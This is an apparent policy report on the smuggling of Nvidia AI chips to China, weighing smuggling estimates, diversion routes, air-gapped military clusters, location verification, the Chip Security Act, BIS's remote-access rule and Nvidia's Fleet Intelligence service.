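total = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If 150,000 H100-equivalents are known to have been smuggled into China and investigators detect 25% of smuggling, the total smuggled is 600,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10%, which would put the total at 1.5 million, to 80%, which would put it at about 190,000. Its middle value of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

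Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

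Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI borrowed much of its market method from CNAS, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

As a separate check, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is large. Smugglers may have misled Malaysian customs but not Chinese customs, since China does not prohibit the sale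 of chips that the United States restricts.

### The routes and Nvidia's change of position

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used government records, trade data and company records to map three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users:

- **Direct purchases.** Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the orders went through companies without credentials.
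- **Transshipment.** Fifty shipments, worth about $13.4 million, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- **Hidden ownership.** Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The first two amounts are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate. At about $30,000 per chip, the average in the university purchases, $13.4 million would buy fewer than 450 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that documents explicitly mentioned and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. Its report is therefore more useful for identifying the routes chips take than for estimating how many chips move through them.

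Nvidia long denied that there was a problem. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he "regretfully" believed "that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) quotes both statements.

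The chief executive is more guarded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), where he says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company can stop smuggling alone. Neither the quoted admission nor the written statement includes a number, so they add little to CSET's September conclusion that diversion was "indisputable" but its exact volume was unknown.

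Smuggled chips may provide a third of the computing power in China. In October, Nvidia was still describing smuggling as "a drop in the bucket," which is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate if it refers to the world's supply of chips, but is misleading about China.

### 32 chips on China Telecom's network

In October 2026, the Israeli security company Lava said it had found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, which is state-owned. US rules bar the sale of these chips to China. The Information's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* first reported the claim.

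Lava found the chips through exposed GPU readings rather than a location ping, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026). The readings came from DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that publishes them for an operator's monitoring software to collect, and were accessible without a password. On an air-gapped cluster, the same careless setup would not have exposed the readings to outsiders.

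Even after this discovery, Lava could not determine where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Their owner is also unclear, because telecommunications companies carry traffic and host machines for other businesses. The find was small, since 32 chips fill only four typical servers.

Cases found through network traces overrepresent connected chips. An internet scan would find only connected chips whether 5% or 95% of diverted chips were offline, so researchers cannot use its results to estimate the offline share.

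Other kinds of evidence, such as loan paperwork, can expose an isolated cluster. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes Blackwell servers that two companies installed in a Shanghai data center. One company had offered its hardware as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. A serial number in the paperwork identified a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The loan filing would have revealed the rack even if it had never been connected to a network.

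Finished models can also provide evidence of the chips used to make them. Researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). A model built on an offline cluster could reveal similar traces if the cluster's owner released it. But such traces don't show that anyone smuggled chips, because the developers may have used data centers abroad.

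Each kind of evidence has its own blind spot:

| Evidence | How it came to light | Could it expose an offline cluster? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chips on China Telecom's network | Monitoring data open to the internet | No | Isolated or careful operators |
| Blackwell servers in Shanghai | Loan filings | Yes | Buyers that do not borrow against their chips |
| 56 chips at universities and institutes | Government records | Yes | Secret purchases |
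| Chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed | Audit of the importer | Yes, by their absence from the declared sites | The identity of the final user |
| Blackwell traces in six models | Study of the models | Yes, if the owner releases the model | Models that stay private |

A military program that bought secretly, released nothing and stayed offline would leave none of these traces except a gap at the importer.

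### What is known about military buyers

C4ADS provides the most direct evidence on state laboratories. Most of the universities and institutes it identified have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. The December indictment in the Super Micro case also alleges a link to a company that develops missile and radar parts. Some diverted chips therefore probably reach defense researchers.

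The published findings don't establish how the buyers use the 56 chips or whether the chips are connected. A university that works on weapons also has medical researchers and students, and a laboratory with defense ties may keep its servers on an ordinary campus network. The argument that the chips are isolated rests on analogy with other countries' practice, such as the offline system that Microsoft built for US intelligence agencies. That analogy is good if the chips are used for classified work, but poor if they are in a university computer room.

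The known purchases are far too small to train a leading model. If all 56 chips were H100s in one cluster, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would need about 14 years to perform 10^25 operations. But running a finished model takes much less hardware. About 25 H100s have enough memory to hold a model with a trillion weights, and Chinese developers publish some strong models that anyone can download. A small offline cluster could therefore be valuable to an intelligence agency.

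Even a small offline share could also be many chips. If 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate were in isolated military clusters, those clusters would hold 6,600 H100-equivalents, more than a hundred times the number of chips in the university purchases. They could perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks. The true share could be well above or below 1%.

### Do remote checks miss the users who matter most?

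*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes critics' doubts about location checks. Critics point out that a chip may innocently fail to respond because it is behind a firewall, air-gapped, or not running, since large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

Some critics could go further and argue that remote checks miss the military users who matter most. This assumes that military users get diverted chips, keep them offline, and matter more than other users. The evidence on state laboratories supports the claim that military users get diverted chips, but does not establish the scale. It is plausible that they keep the chips offline for secret work, but there is no public record of it.

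Whether military users matter most depends on the purpose of the controls. At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, stressed the danger of the Chinese military using American technology, while Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, spoke of a race with China to develop AI (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If the goal is to stay ahead in that race, a company with 50,000 connected chips matters more than a ministry with 500 isolated ones.

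The two groups of users also overlap. A company could train a model on a connected commercial cluster and give it to the armed forces on a drive. Stopping the company from getting chips would then limit what the military could run, even if no checks covered the military's own chips.

A disconnected military cluster will not answer a ping, but the missing replies can still be informative if its chips were declared for use somewhere else. Suppose a front company tells the exporter that it will install 5,000 chips in a commercial cloud in Malaysia, then sells them to a weapons institute in China. A working commercial cloud could normally answer pings, but no replies arrive from Malaysia. The overseer learns that the chips are not responding from their declared site, but learns nothing about the institute.

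This works only if the overseer knows the declared site and the front company has not declared that site offline. A smuggler therefore gains more from claiming that the declared site is air-gapped than from air-gapping the site where the chips actually are.

### Do most diverted chips earn money online?

Supporters of remote checks can reply that most diverted chips earn money by serving users online, so checks still raise smugglers' costs and produce leads. The evidence for commercial demand is fairly good. In spring 2025, Chinese distributors began selling banned B200s to suppliers of data centers that serve AI companies, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers, though deliveries were not confirmed.

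Grunewald's example of a commercial user is Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which got the servers from a company whose parent sells liquor online. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, the distributor is renting the servers to an AI developer and did not avoid official paperwork.

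These sources provide little evidence about how many of the chips are online at any time. Data centers that serve the public need a connection, but a company may use some of its chips only for training. The named cases also come from sellers who advertise and borrowers who file documents, so they overrepresent commercial buyers, just as internet scans overrepresent connected ones. Most diverted chips are likely in commercial hands, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate a percentage.

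But an operator can block the landmark servers and still serve Chinese customers, so a ping system would rarely identify a smuggled chip by getting a reply from Shanghai. Most of its leads would come from chips that were supposed to reply from places like Malaysia and didn't, and a chip smuggled to Shanghai would fail to reply whether it was online or not.

The dispute over Megaspeed shows both the value and the limits of such leads. If the company's chips had been pinged regularly, 50,000 of them failing to respond would have prompted questions well before an audit. But if they were in warehouses, as Nvidia's later account suggests, they would have been silent for an innocent reason, and someone would still have had to visit and switch on some of the servers to check.

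Checks would raise smugglers' costs in a similar way. Non-working replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme cannot sign a challenge, so a smuggler would need real chips at the declared site, stolen keys or a believable excuse for not responding. Real chips and stolen keys are expensive, but an excuse costs almost nothing if the rules allow operators to declare offline use without a site visit.

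Location checks are least useful against remote access, because the rented chips are where they should be. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### A commercial cloud, a training cluster and a military site

The effect of disconnection differs among three kinds of cluster that might hold diverted chips in China.

| | Commercial cloud | Company's private training cluster | Military site |
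|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an outside connection? | Yes, to serve customers | Not while training | No, if users work on site |
| Likely to answer an American ping? | No, because the operator can block it | No | No |
| Traces other than pings | Customers, loans, exposed monitoring data | Purchases, staff, released models | Suppliers, power use, informants |
| What a full air gap would change | It would end the business | It would remove network traces at modest cost | It would remove network traces, and the site may already have one |

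Disconnection protects commercial clouds least, because a cloud would lose its customers if it were fully air-gapped. The operator has to advertise its chips while hiding them. China's tolerance of the trade makes that easier, but mistakes like the one on China Telecom's network will probably keep exposing some of these chips.

A private training cluster can stay offline at modest cost, and companies have been willing to move data by hand. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with training data on hard drives, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and bring them home. The chips in this case were abroad rather than smuggled, but the same method would work for an isolated cluster in China. If the developer later released the model, traces the chips left in it might reveal what kind of hardware was used.

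Outside investigators looking into a military site would depend on suppliers and informants with or without location checks. An air gap deprives them only of accidental network traces, which a careful site would avoid leaving anyway. The best chance to stop the chips comes earlier, while exporters, brokers and shipping companies still have them.

### Trackers in the boxes

US authorities have tried to follow some chips during that earlier stage. In Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, two people with direct knowledge said the authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments under investigation. American investigators have used such devices for decades to follow other controlled goods, including airplane parts.

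Five people in the server supply chain also told Reuters that they knew of trackers in shipments of servers from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. The trackers are usually hidden in the packaging. In a 2024 case involving Dell servers, large trackers were on the shipping boxes and smaller ones were inside the packaging and the servers.

A tracker does not need the chip to be switched on, so it can work when pings cannot. It could show that a shipment bound for Malaysia had continued to China, and might lead investigators to the building where the servers ended up. Air-gapping the servers after delivery would not erase that record.

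Smugglers can defeat trackers in the packaging by repacking the servers, as the logistics company in the alleged Super Micro scheme did. A device inside a server is harder to find, but a wary buyer can open the machine and look. Investigators also have to choose a shipment before it leaves, so they can use trackers only in cases that already look suspicious. Reuters could not determine how often the authorities have used trackers on chips.

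## How do laws and export rules treat disconnected sites?

No US law yet requires location verification for exported AI chips. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of check on every data-center chip sent abroad. The check would not have to run over a network, so a lawful air-gapped site could comply. BIS's November rule on remote access targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad and is harder to apply to a site that nobody can reach from outside.

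### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under this version, the Commerce Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. The Act covers only products meant for data centers, within the chip classes that already need export licenses. It excludes ordinary central processors and the chips in network switches.

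The requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands, so a chip that is already abroad and stays with the same user would not need a mechanism. That leaves out lawful air-gapped clusters that are already running, as well as chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates numbered in the hundreds of thousands by the end of 2025. The Act also sets no requirements for chips inside the United States, so someone could buy servers in California and smuggle them out without anyone having been required to secure the chips.

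The deadlines run from the date of enactment. The last column of the table assumes that this is December 31, 2026.

| Time allowed | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 29, 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes proposed regulations | September 27, 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rule, and the start of the requirement | December 31, 2027 |
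| 2 years | First assessment of stronger mechanisms, repeated annually for three years | December 31, 2028 |

If Commerce used all the time allowed for the proposed regulations, it would have only 95 days to collect comments and finish the rule. The first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. Techniques that mature later could be required only after an assessment of stronger mechanisms, and Commerce could take up to two years after each assessment to impose the recommended mechanisms. On this timetable, the first stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

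The Secretary may also keep a record of the location and current end user of each chip. An overseer needs such a record to notice that a chip is missing, so it is a weakness that keeping one is optional. To compile it, the Secretary may demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. The list does not name operators, although an operator that guards its own building arguably provides "physical security".

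The final rule may also, but does not have to, require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under that requirement, a chip's unexplained failure to respond would have to be reported even if nobody had evidence of smuggling.

### Kill switches, geofencing and new hardware

The Act's "rules of construction" limit how courts and officials may interpret it. Under these rules, the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (one that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or anything else that may hinder how a chip works. It also does not direct the Secretary to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

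These clauses limit what Congress is ordering, but they are not outright bans. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law, so an administration that wanted off-switches could still look for authority there. Even so, the Act does not encourage offline licensing, the only design that would stop a diverted chip from working at an undiscovered site.

The June text also requires the Defense Department to report within 180 days, and then annually, on how China's Rocket Force uses AI and exploits American and allied chips. Very little public evidence exists about military users of diverted chips, so even a short report could help. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, which would probably contain any details about particular clusters.

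### Which checks could an offline site pass?

The Act's definition of a chip security mechanism names three methods and lets the Secretary approve others. It never mentions air gaps.

| Method in the Act | Could a fully air-gapped site use it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Yes | Someone has to be let in |
| Periodic attestations by a trusted operator | Yes, if the operator qualifies | Few foreign ministries would qualify on their own |
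| Ping-based location verification | No | The timing needs a live connection |
| Other methods the Secretary approves | Possibly | They must show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip |

An attestation here is a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, not the cryptographic proof of identity that a chip produces. The company would normally be headquartered in the United States or be a subsidiary of a company that is. It must certify that it has continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company running an isolated data center for an allied government could probably meet those conditions.

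A defense ministry that ran its own cluster would have more trouble qualifying. The Secretary may accept statements from other kinds of entities if they are found to be "reliable", but the conditions on control mention only companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. Commerce would have to decide whether a foreign operator can qualify on its own.

The open category could include several methods described earlier, such as random return requests or an inspector who collects signed replies from the chips. Offline licensing would be a poor fit because it does not show where a chip is.

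The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, suggests on-site audits for air-gapped data centers. The Act allows this option but does not guarantee it, because the Secretary chooses the method and may choose differently for different regions and companies. Commerce could require pings for every chip in Malaysia, and a lawful isolated site there would then have to connect or go without new chips. Commerce could also make the opposite mistake and accept a yearly inventory from any buyer that claimed to be offline, an exemption smugglers could exploit.

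A separate concern is that chips BIS has licensed for China could be diverted from one Chinese user to another, perhaps from a commercial data center to an isolated military one. A ping can confirm that a chip is still in China, but not that the approved user still has it. An audit at the approved address could reveal that the chips were gone, if the Chinese authorities allowed a proper one.

### From the 2025 bill to the defense bill

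Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Huizenga and other House members introduced a companion bill the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill in March 2026. By June, the text was much longer and more flexible than the original, with a longer timetable and provisions accepting methods that need no signal from the chip.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
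|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | A mechanism that verifies location | Any approved mechanism, including audits |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, after a report and proposed regulations |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Required from license holders with credible information | Left to the final rule |
| Path for an air-gapped site | None stated | Audits or a trusted operator's attestations |

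The change removed the conflict between the Act and lawful air gaps, but it moved the hard decisions to Commerce. A classified cluster would have had difficulty complying with the 2025 bill. Complying with the 2026 text could be easy or very demanding, depending on what an audit must include.

Supporters then attached the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets US defense policy each year. Sponsors often add other measures to this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. For example, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026) has divisions on water projects and forests. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to include three export-control measures aimed at China. The House passed its defense bill on July 22,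 and on December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released the text negotiated with the House (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (December 9, 2026) reports that the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Both chambers were expected to vote within days, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Negotiators may also have changed details of its June text.

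In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. A year later, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, approved the three bills shortly before Jensen Huang's public hearing on smuggling. The Business Times attributes the bills' momentum partly to bipartisan criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export law.

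### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, objects that the required mechanisms may not be feasible. This was a good argument against the 2025 bill, which gave Commerce 180 days to put location checks on every covered chip, but it is weaker against Huizenga's June text. That version limits the first requirement to feasible techniques, does not require hardware to be redesigned for location checks, and lets Commerce accept audits where pings don't work. Engineers have also demonstrated a signed location check on the H100.

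The feasibility of auditing offline sites depends mostly on staffing. BIS has few inspectors and no accredited private auditors yet. If Commerce wrote a demanding audit rule without funding it, officials would be tempted to accept paperwork instead of visiting sites.

Cybersecurity groups warn that a new checking mechanism could give attackers a weakness to exploit. For connected chips, the seriousness of this risk will depend on the quality of the software. Using audits at an air-gapped site avoids almost all of the risk because no one has to open a connection or install anything. The Act requires the later assessments to examine new vulnerabilities and requires Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

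These critics have paid too little attention to the record of chips. A complete record would list the address and user of every exported AI chip, including those in allied defense ministries. A spy who copied it would learn where the isolated clusters were without breaking into any of them. Commerce could keep classified sites in a separate, better-protected list, but the June text does not require one. For secure information sharing between companies, the text requires the Secretary only to ask for public feedback on possible guidance.

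### What counts as a "periodic" audit?

Rehman's objection that a "periodic" audit lets a dishonest operator prepare is harder to answer from the text. The Act does not say how often auditors must come, how much warning they may give, who may employ them or whether they must switch anything on. It also accepts "inventories", which might mean only a count of boxes. Replicas could pass such a count, and the smugglers in the alleged Super Micro scheme had warehouses full of them.

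The time between audits matters as well as the notice given before them. If auditors came once a year, a smuggler who moved a cluster of 10,000 H100s the day after a visit would have almost a year before the next one. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in that time, more than ten times the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Quarterly visits would reduce this to about 3 × 10^25, still enough for a large training run.

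Supporters can fairly reply that "periodic" audits need not be announced in advance. The Act does not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits, random samples of serial numbers and a signed reply from each chip in the sample. Those requirements would make the audit path at least as demanding as a ping. If Commerce did not impose them, the audit path would be the easiest way around the law, and a company planning to divert chips would have a reason to call its site air-gapped.

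After consulting other departments, the Secretary may waive any of the Act's requirements on finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. The Secretary must also find that existing export powers have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips available in sufficient volume. Congress gets at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are hard to meet while Huawei is well behind, and the inconvenience of auditing isolated sites would not satisfy them.

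### The November rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS will consider applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

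The threshold for "significant" is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Smaller cloud customers are therefore mostly unaffected, while a company that wants to train a leading model will need far more than 760 chips. Data centers that were above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, so it could still adjust the threshold.

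The same rule extended license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its exemption for buyers with US headquarters requires the exporter or other party moving the chips to file reports about the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly.

### Where the rule leaves isolated sites

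BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls through "remote computing arrangements". A fully air-gapped cluster has no remote customers, so its operator ordinarily would not need this license. But the license requirement is worded more broadly than that purpose. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company, without saying that the access must be over a network.

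In 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives. If they did the same today at an isolated data center with 2,000 H200s, BIS could argue that the owner was giving their company access to a significant amount of computing power. The owner could reply that the rule is about remote access and that the engineers were on site. The rule's wording favors BIS, but a clarification in the final rule would be useful.

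The method of counting also favors isolated sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Air-gapped sites do none of this, so each would presumably count separately. An operator could let Chinese customers use ten isolated sites with 700 H200s each, or 7,000 chips in total, and stay below the threshold at every site. The customers could not easily combine the sites to train one model, and if each H200 ran at the same rate as an H100, a single 700-chip site would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. However, 700 chips can run a finished model for many users.

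An operator cannot avoid the rule by isolating a cluster only until the chips have arrived. According to Morrison Foerster, a later change of use also needs a license, even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original export. For example, the owner of an offline cluster in Thailand would break the rule by connecting it to a large Chinese customer without a license. Operators could still evade the rule in practice, because it relies on data centers to investigate their customers' ownership, and a dishonest operator is unlikely to report what it finds.

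Older rules matter more for clusters that stay isolated. The license requirement for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever they take delivery, dates from November 2023. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule left the requirement's status uncertain until BIS confirmed it in guidance in May. The requirement covers a Beijing company's cluster in Kuala Lumpur even if the cluster never connects to a network.

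The conditions on chips licensed for use inside China also focus on network access. Under the January policy in the Federal Register, the recipient must screen its customers rigorously to prevent "unauthorized remote access". A site with no outside connection meets that condition automatically. The condition does not help an overseer find out who uses the machines in person, although the general bans on military users still apply.

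The licenses for the five named countries may be the rule's most useful part for offline sites. BIS can now question a non-American buyer in Malaysia before the chips leave, while the buyer still needs its approval. It could also require an installation address and an inspection soon after delivery as conditions of any license for an air-gapped cluster. Buyers headquartered in the United States would not face these checks, and they would also find the Chip Security Act's attestation path easiest to use. Trusting them this way is reasonable for large cloud companies with reputations to protect, but the trust should have limits, since prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company, took part in diverting its servers.

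### Data centers approved in advance

BIS also runs the Data Center Validated End User program, which already depends on records and visits. It created the program in autumn 2024 to let trusted foreign data centers receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. Before approving a company, officials examine its customers, its physical and electronic security, and its plans for the chips. Sites in China are not eligible.

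An approved data center must keep an inventory of its chips, report to BIS twice a year, and let US officials carry out on-site reviews. An air-gapped site can do all of this without a network connection, because staff can compile the inventory by hand and send the report from another building.

The inventory alone is weak evidence because the operator writes it. Suppose a site sold 1,000 of its 20,000 chips the day after sending a report. An honest operator would record the sale in the next report, up to six months later, but a dishonest one would keep listing all 20,000 until a reviewer checked the racks. With 5% of the chips missing, a random check of about 60 would probably expose the fraud, provided the operator could not pass off replicas.

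The twice-yearly report is more useful as a commitment. It puts the operator's claims on record, and BIS can punish a false claim without proving where the missing chips went. An approved company that lies also risks losing its approval. The November rule probably makes that approval more valuable in places like Malaysia and Thailand, where a company without US headquarters would otherwise need ordinary licenses.

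The program would be a sensible model for how the Chip Security Act treats isolated sites. Before receiving chips, rather than after someone became suspicious, an operator would declare the site, keep a log and accept visits. But a government that isolates a cluster to keep foreigners out may refuse those terms, and smugglers have no reason to apply.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Much of the evidence on transit routes concerns these two countries. Unlike BIS, their officials can inspect a warehouse without asking another government, compare customs declarations with the contents of a box, and get a data center's electricity bills.

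In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit under its Strategic Trade Act to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country to another destination. The same law requires 30 days' notice for unlisted goods that a trader knows or suspects someone will misuse. The permit requirement applies whether or not anyone later connects the chips to a network, so it suits isolated clusters better than a rule about cloud customers would.

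However, the permit does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia, and it depends on traders being honest at the border. The large gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence of whether the permit works, because Malaysia required it for only about the last quarter of that period. But it does suggest that many traders were not declaring their shipments accurately before the permit began.

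Singapore has relied more on its criminal law. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and the Singaporean government did not know whether they had stayed there. A fraud charge depends on what a buyer told a seller, so prosecutors can bring one without tracing the chips to their final location. In October 2025, Singapore's police said they were investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of local law.

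The two governments have reasons to be cautious because data centers bring them investment and China is a major trading partner. Singapore has said it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported on November 17 that Singapore was reviewing the new US rule.

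The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and that the United States could respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in its export-control system. These threats give a host government a reason to help with inspections, but they may also discourage it from looking too hard if finding a diverted cluster would be taken as proof that it had tolerated one.

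## What have chip makers and cloud companies done?

Nvidia first offered its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, as a free option for customers. About a year later, on November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must run the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service works over the internet, and Nvidia did not explain in the announcement what offline customers should do. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems that can stay disconnected for years, so they have had to find ways to update, license and support machines they cannot reach remotely.

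### Inside Fleet Intelligence

A data center operator installs Nvidia's agent on each server and enrolls it with a token from Nvidia. Within about five minutes, the server appears in the operator's online inventory. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it reports on a machine but cannot change its settings, and has published the source code so customers can check this. The service became generally available in May 2026, after trials with cloud companies such as Lambda and IREN.

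Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent sends for each server, including the server's public and private internet addresses, the serial number of every GPU, and the versions of the driver and firmware. The agent also sends regular readings of power, temperature, memory use, traffic between chips and how busy the circuits for AI arithmetic are. Like the use meters described earlier, these readings hint at the kind of work but do not identify the model or the person using it.

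The service checks once a day, or whenever the operator asks, that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a key stored on the chip. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

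This check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, the service collects readings but no signed proof of identity, so an auditor has to rely on a serial number reported by software that a dishonest operator would control. This gap matters because the H200, which BIS has licensed for China, is a Hopper chip. Nvidia could probably close it, since researchers have already demonstrated a signed location check on the H100, another Hopper chip.

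It is less clear how the service estimates location. The Decoder describes a delay-based method, but Nvidia's list of collected data includes the server's public internet address and no delay measurements. Nvidia's own servers might measure the delay instead. The method matters because an operator in Shenzhen could appear to have a Malaysian address by routing traffic through a rented server in Kuala Lumpur, but the detour would add delay that a timing check might reveal.

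Nvidia's sample inventory report gives a city, a country and coordinates to four decimal places, or about 10 meters. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the real precision is about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to identify a building.

Each server also has a "compute zone", a label for its site. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the operator supplies this label when enrolling the server, so an auditor should treat it as the operator's unverified claim about where the server is.

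### Who sees the records, and what do they prove?

Nvidia holds the data on its servers, and the customer sees it on a dashboard. The records are also used in BIS audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). One way to supply them is a signed inventory report, which the customer downloads. The report lists the customer's machines and carries Nvidia's digital signature, which an auditor can check with a key that Nvidia publishes.

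The signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the list and that nobody, including the customer, has changed it since. It does not prove that the list is complete, because the customer decides which servers to enroll and can limit a report to one site or group of machines. If a company bought 10,000 chips, enrolled 9,000 and sold the rest to a smuggler, its signed report on the 9,000 would still be genuine. An auditor would find the missing 1,000 only by comparing the report with sales records.

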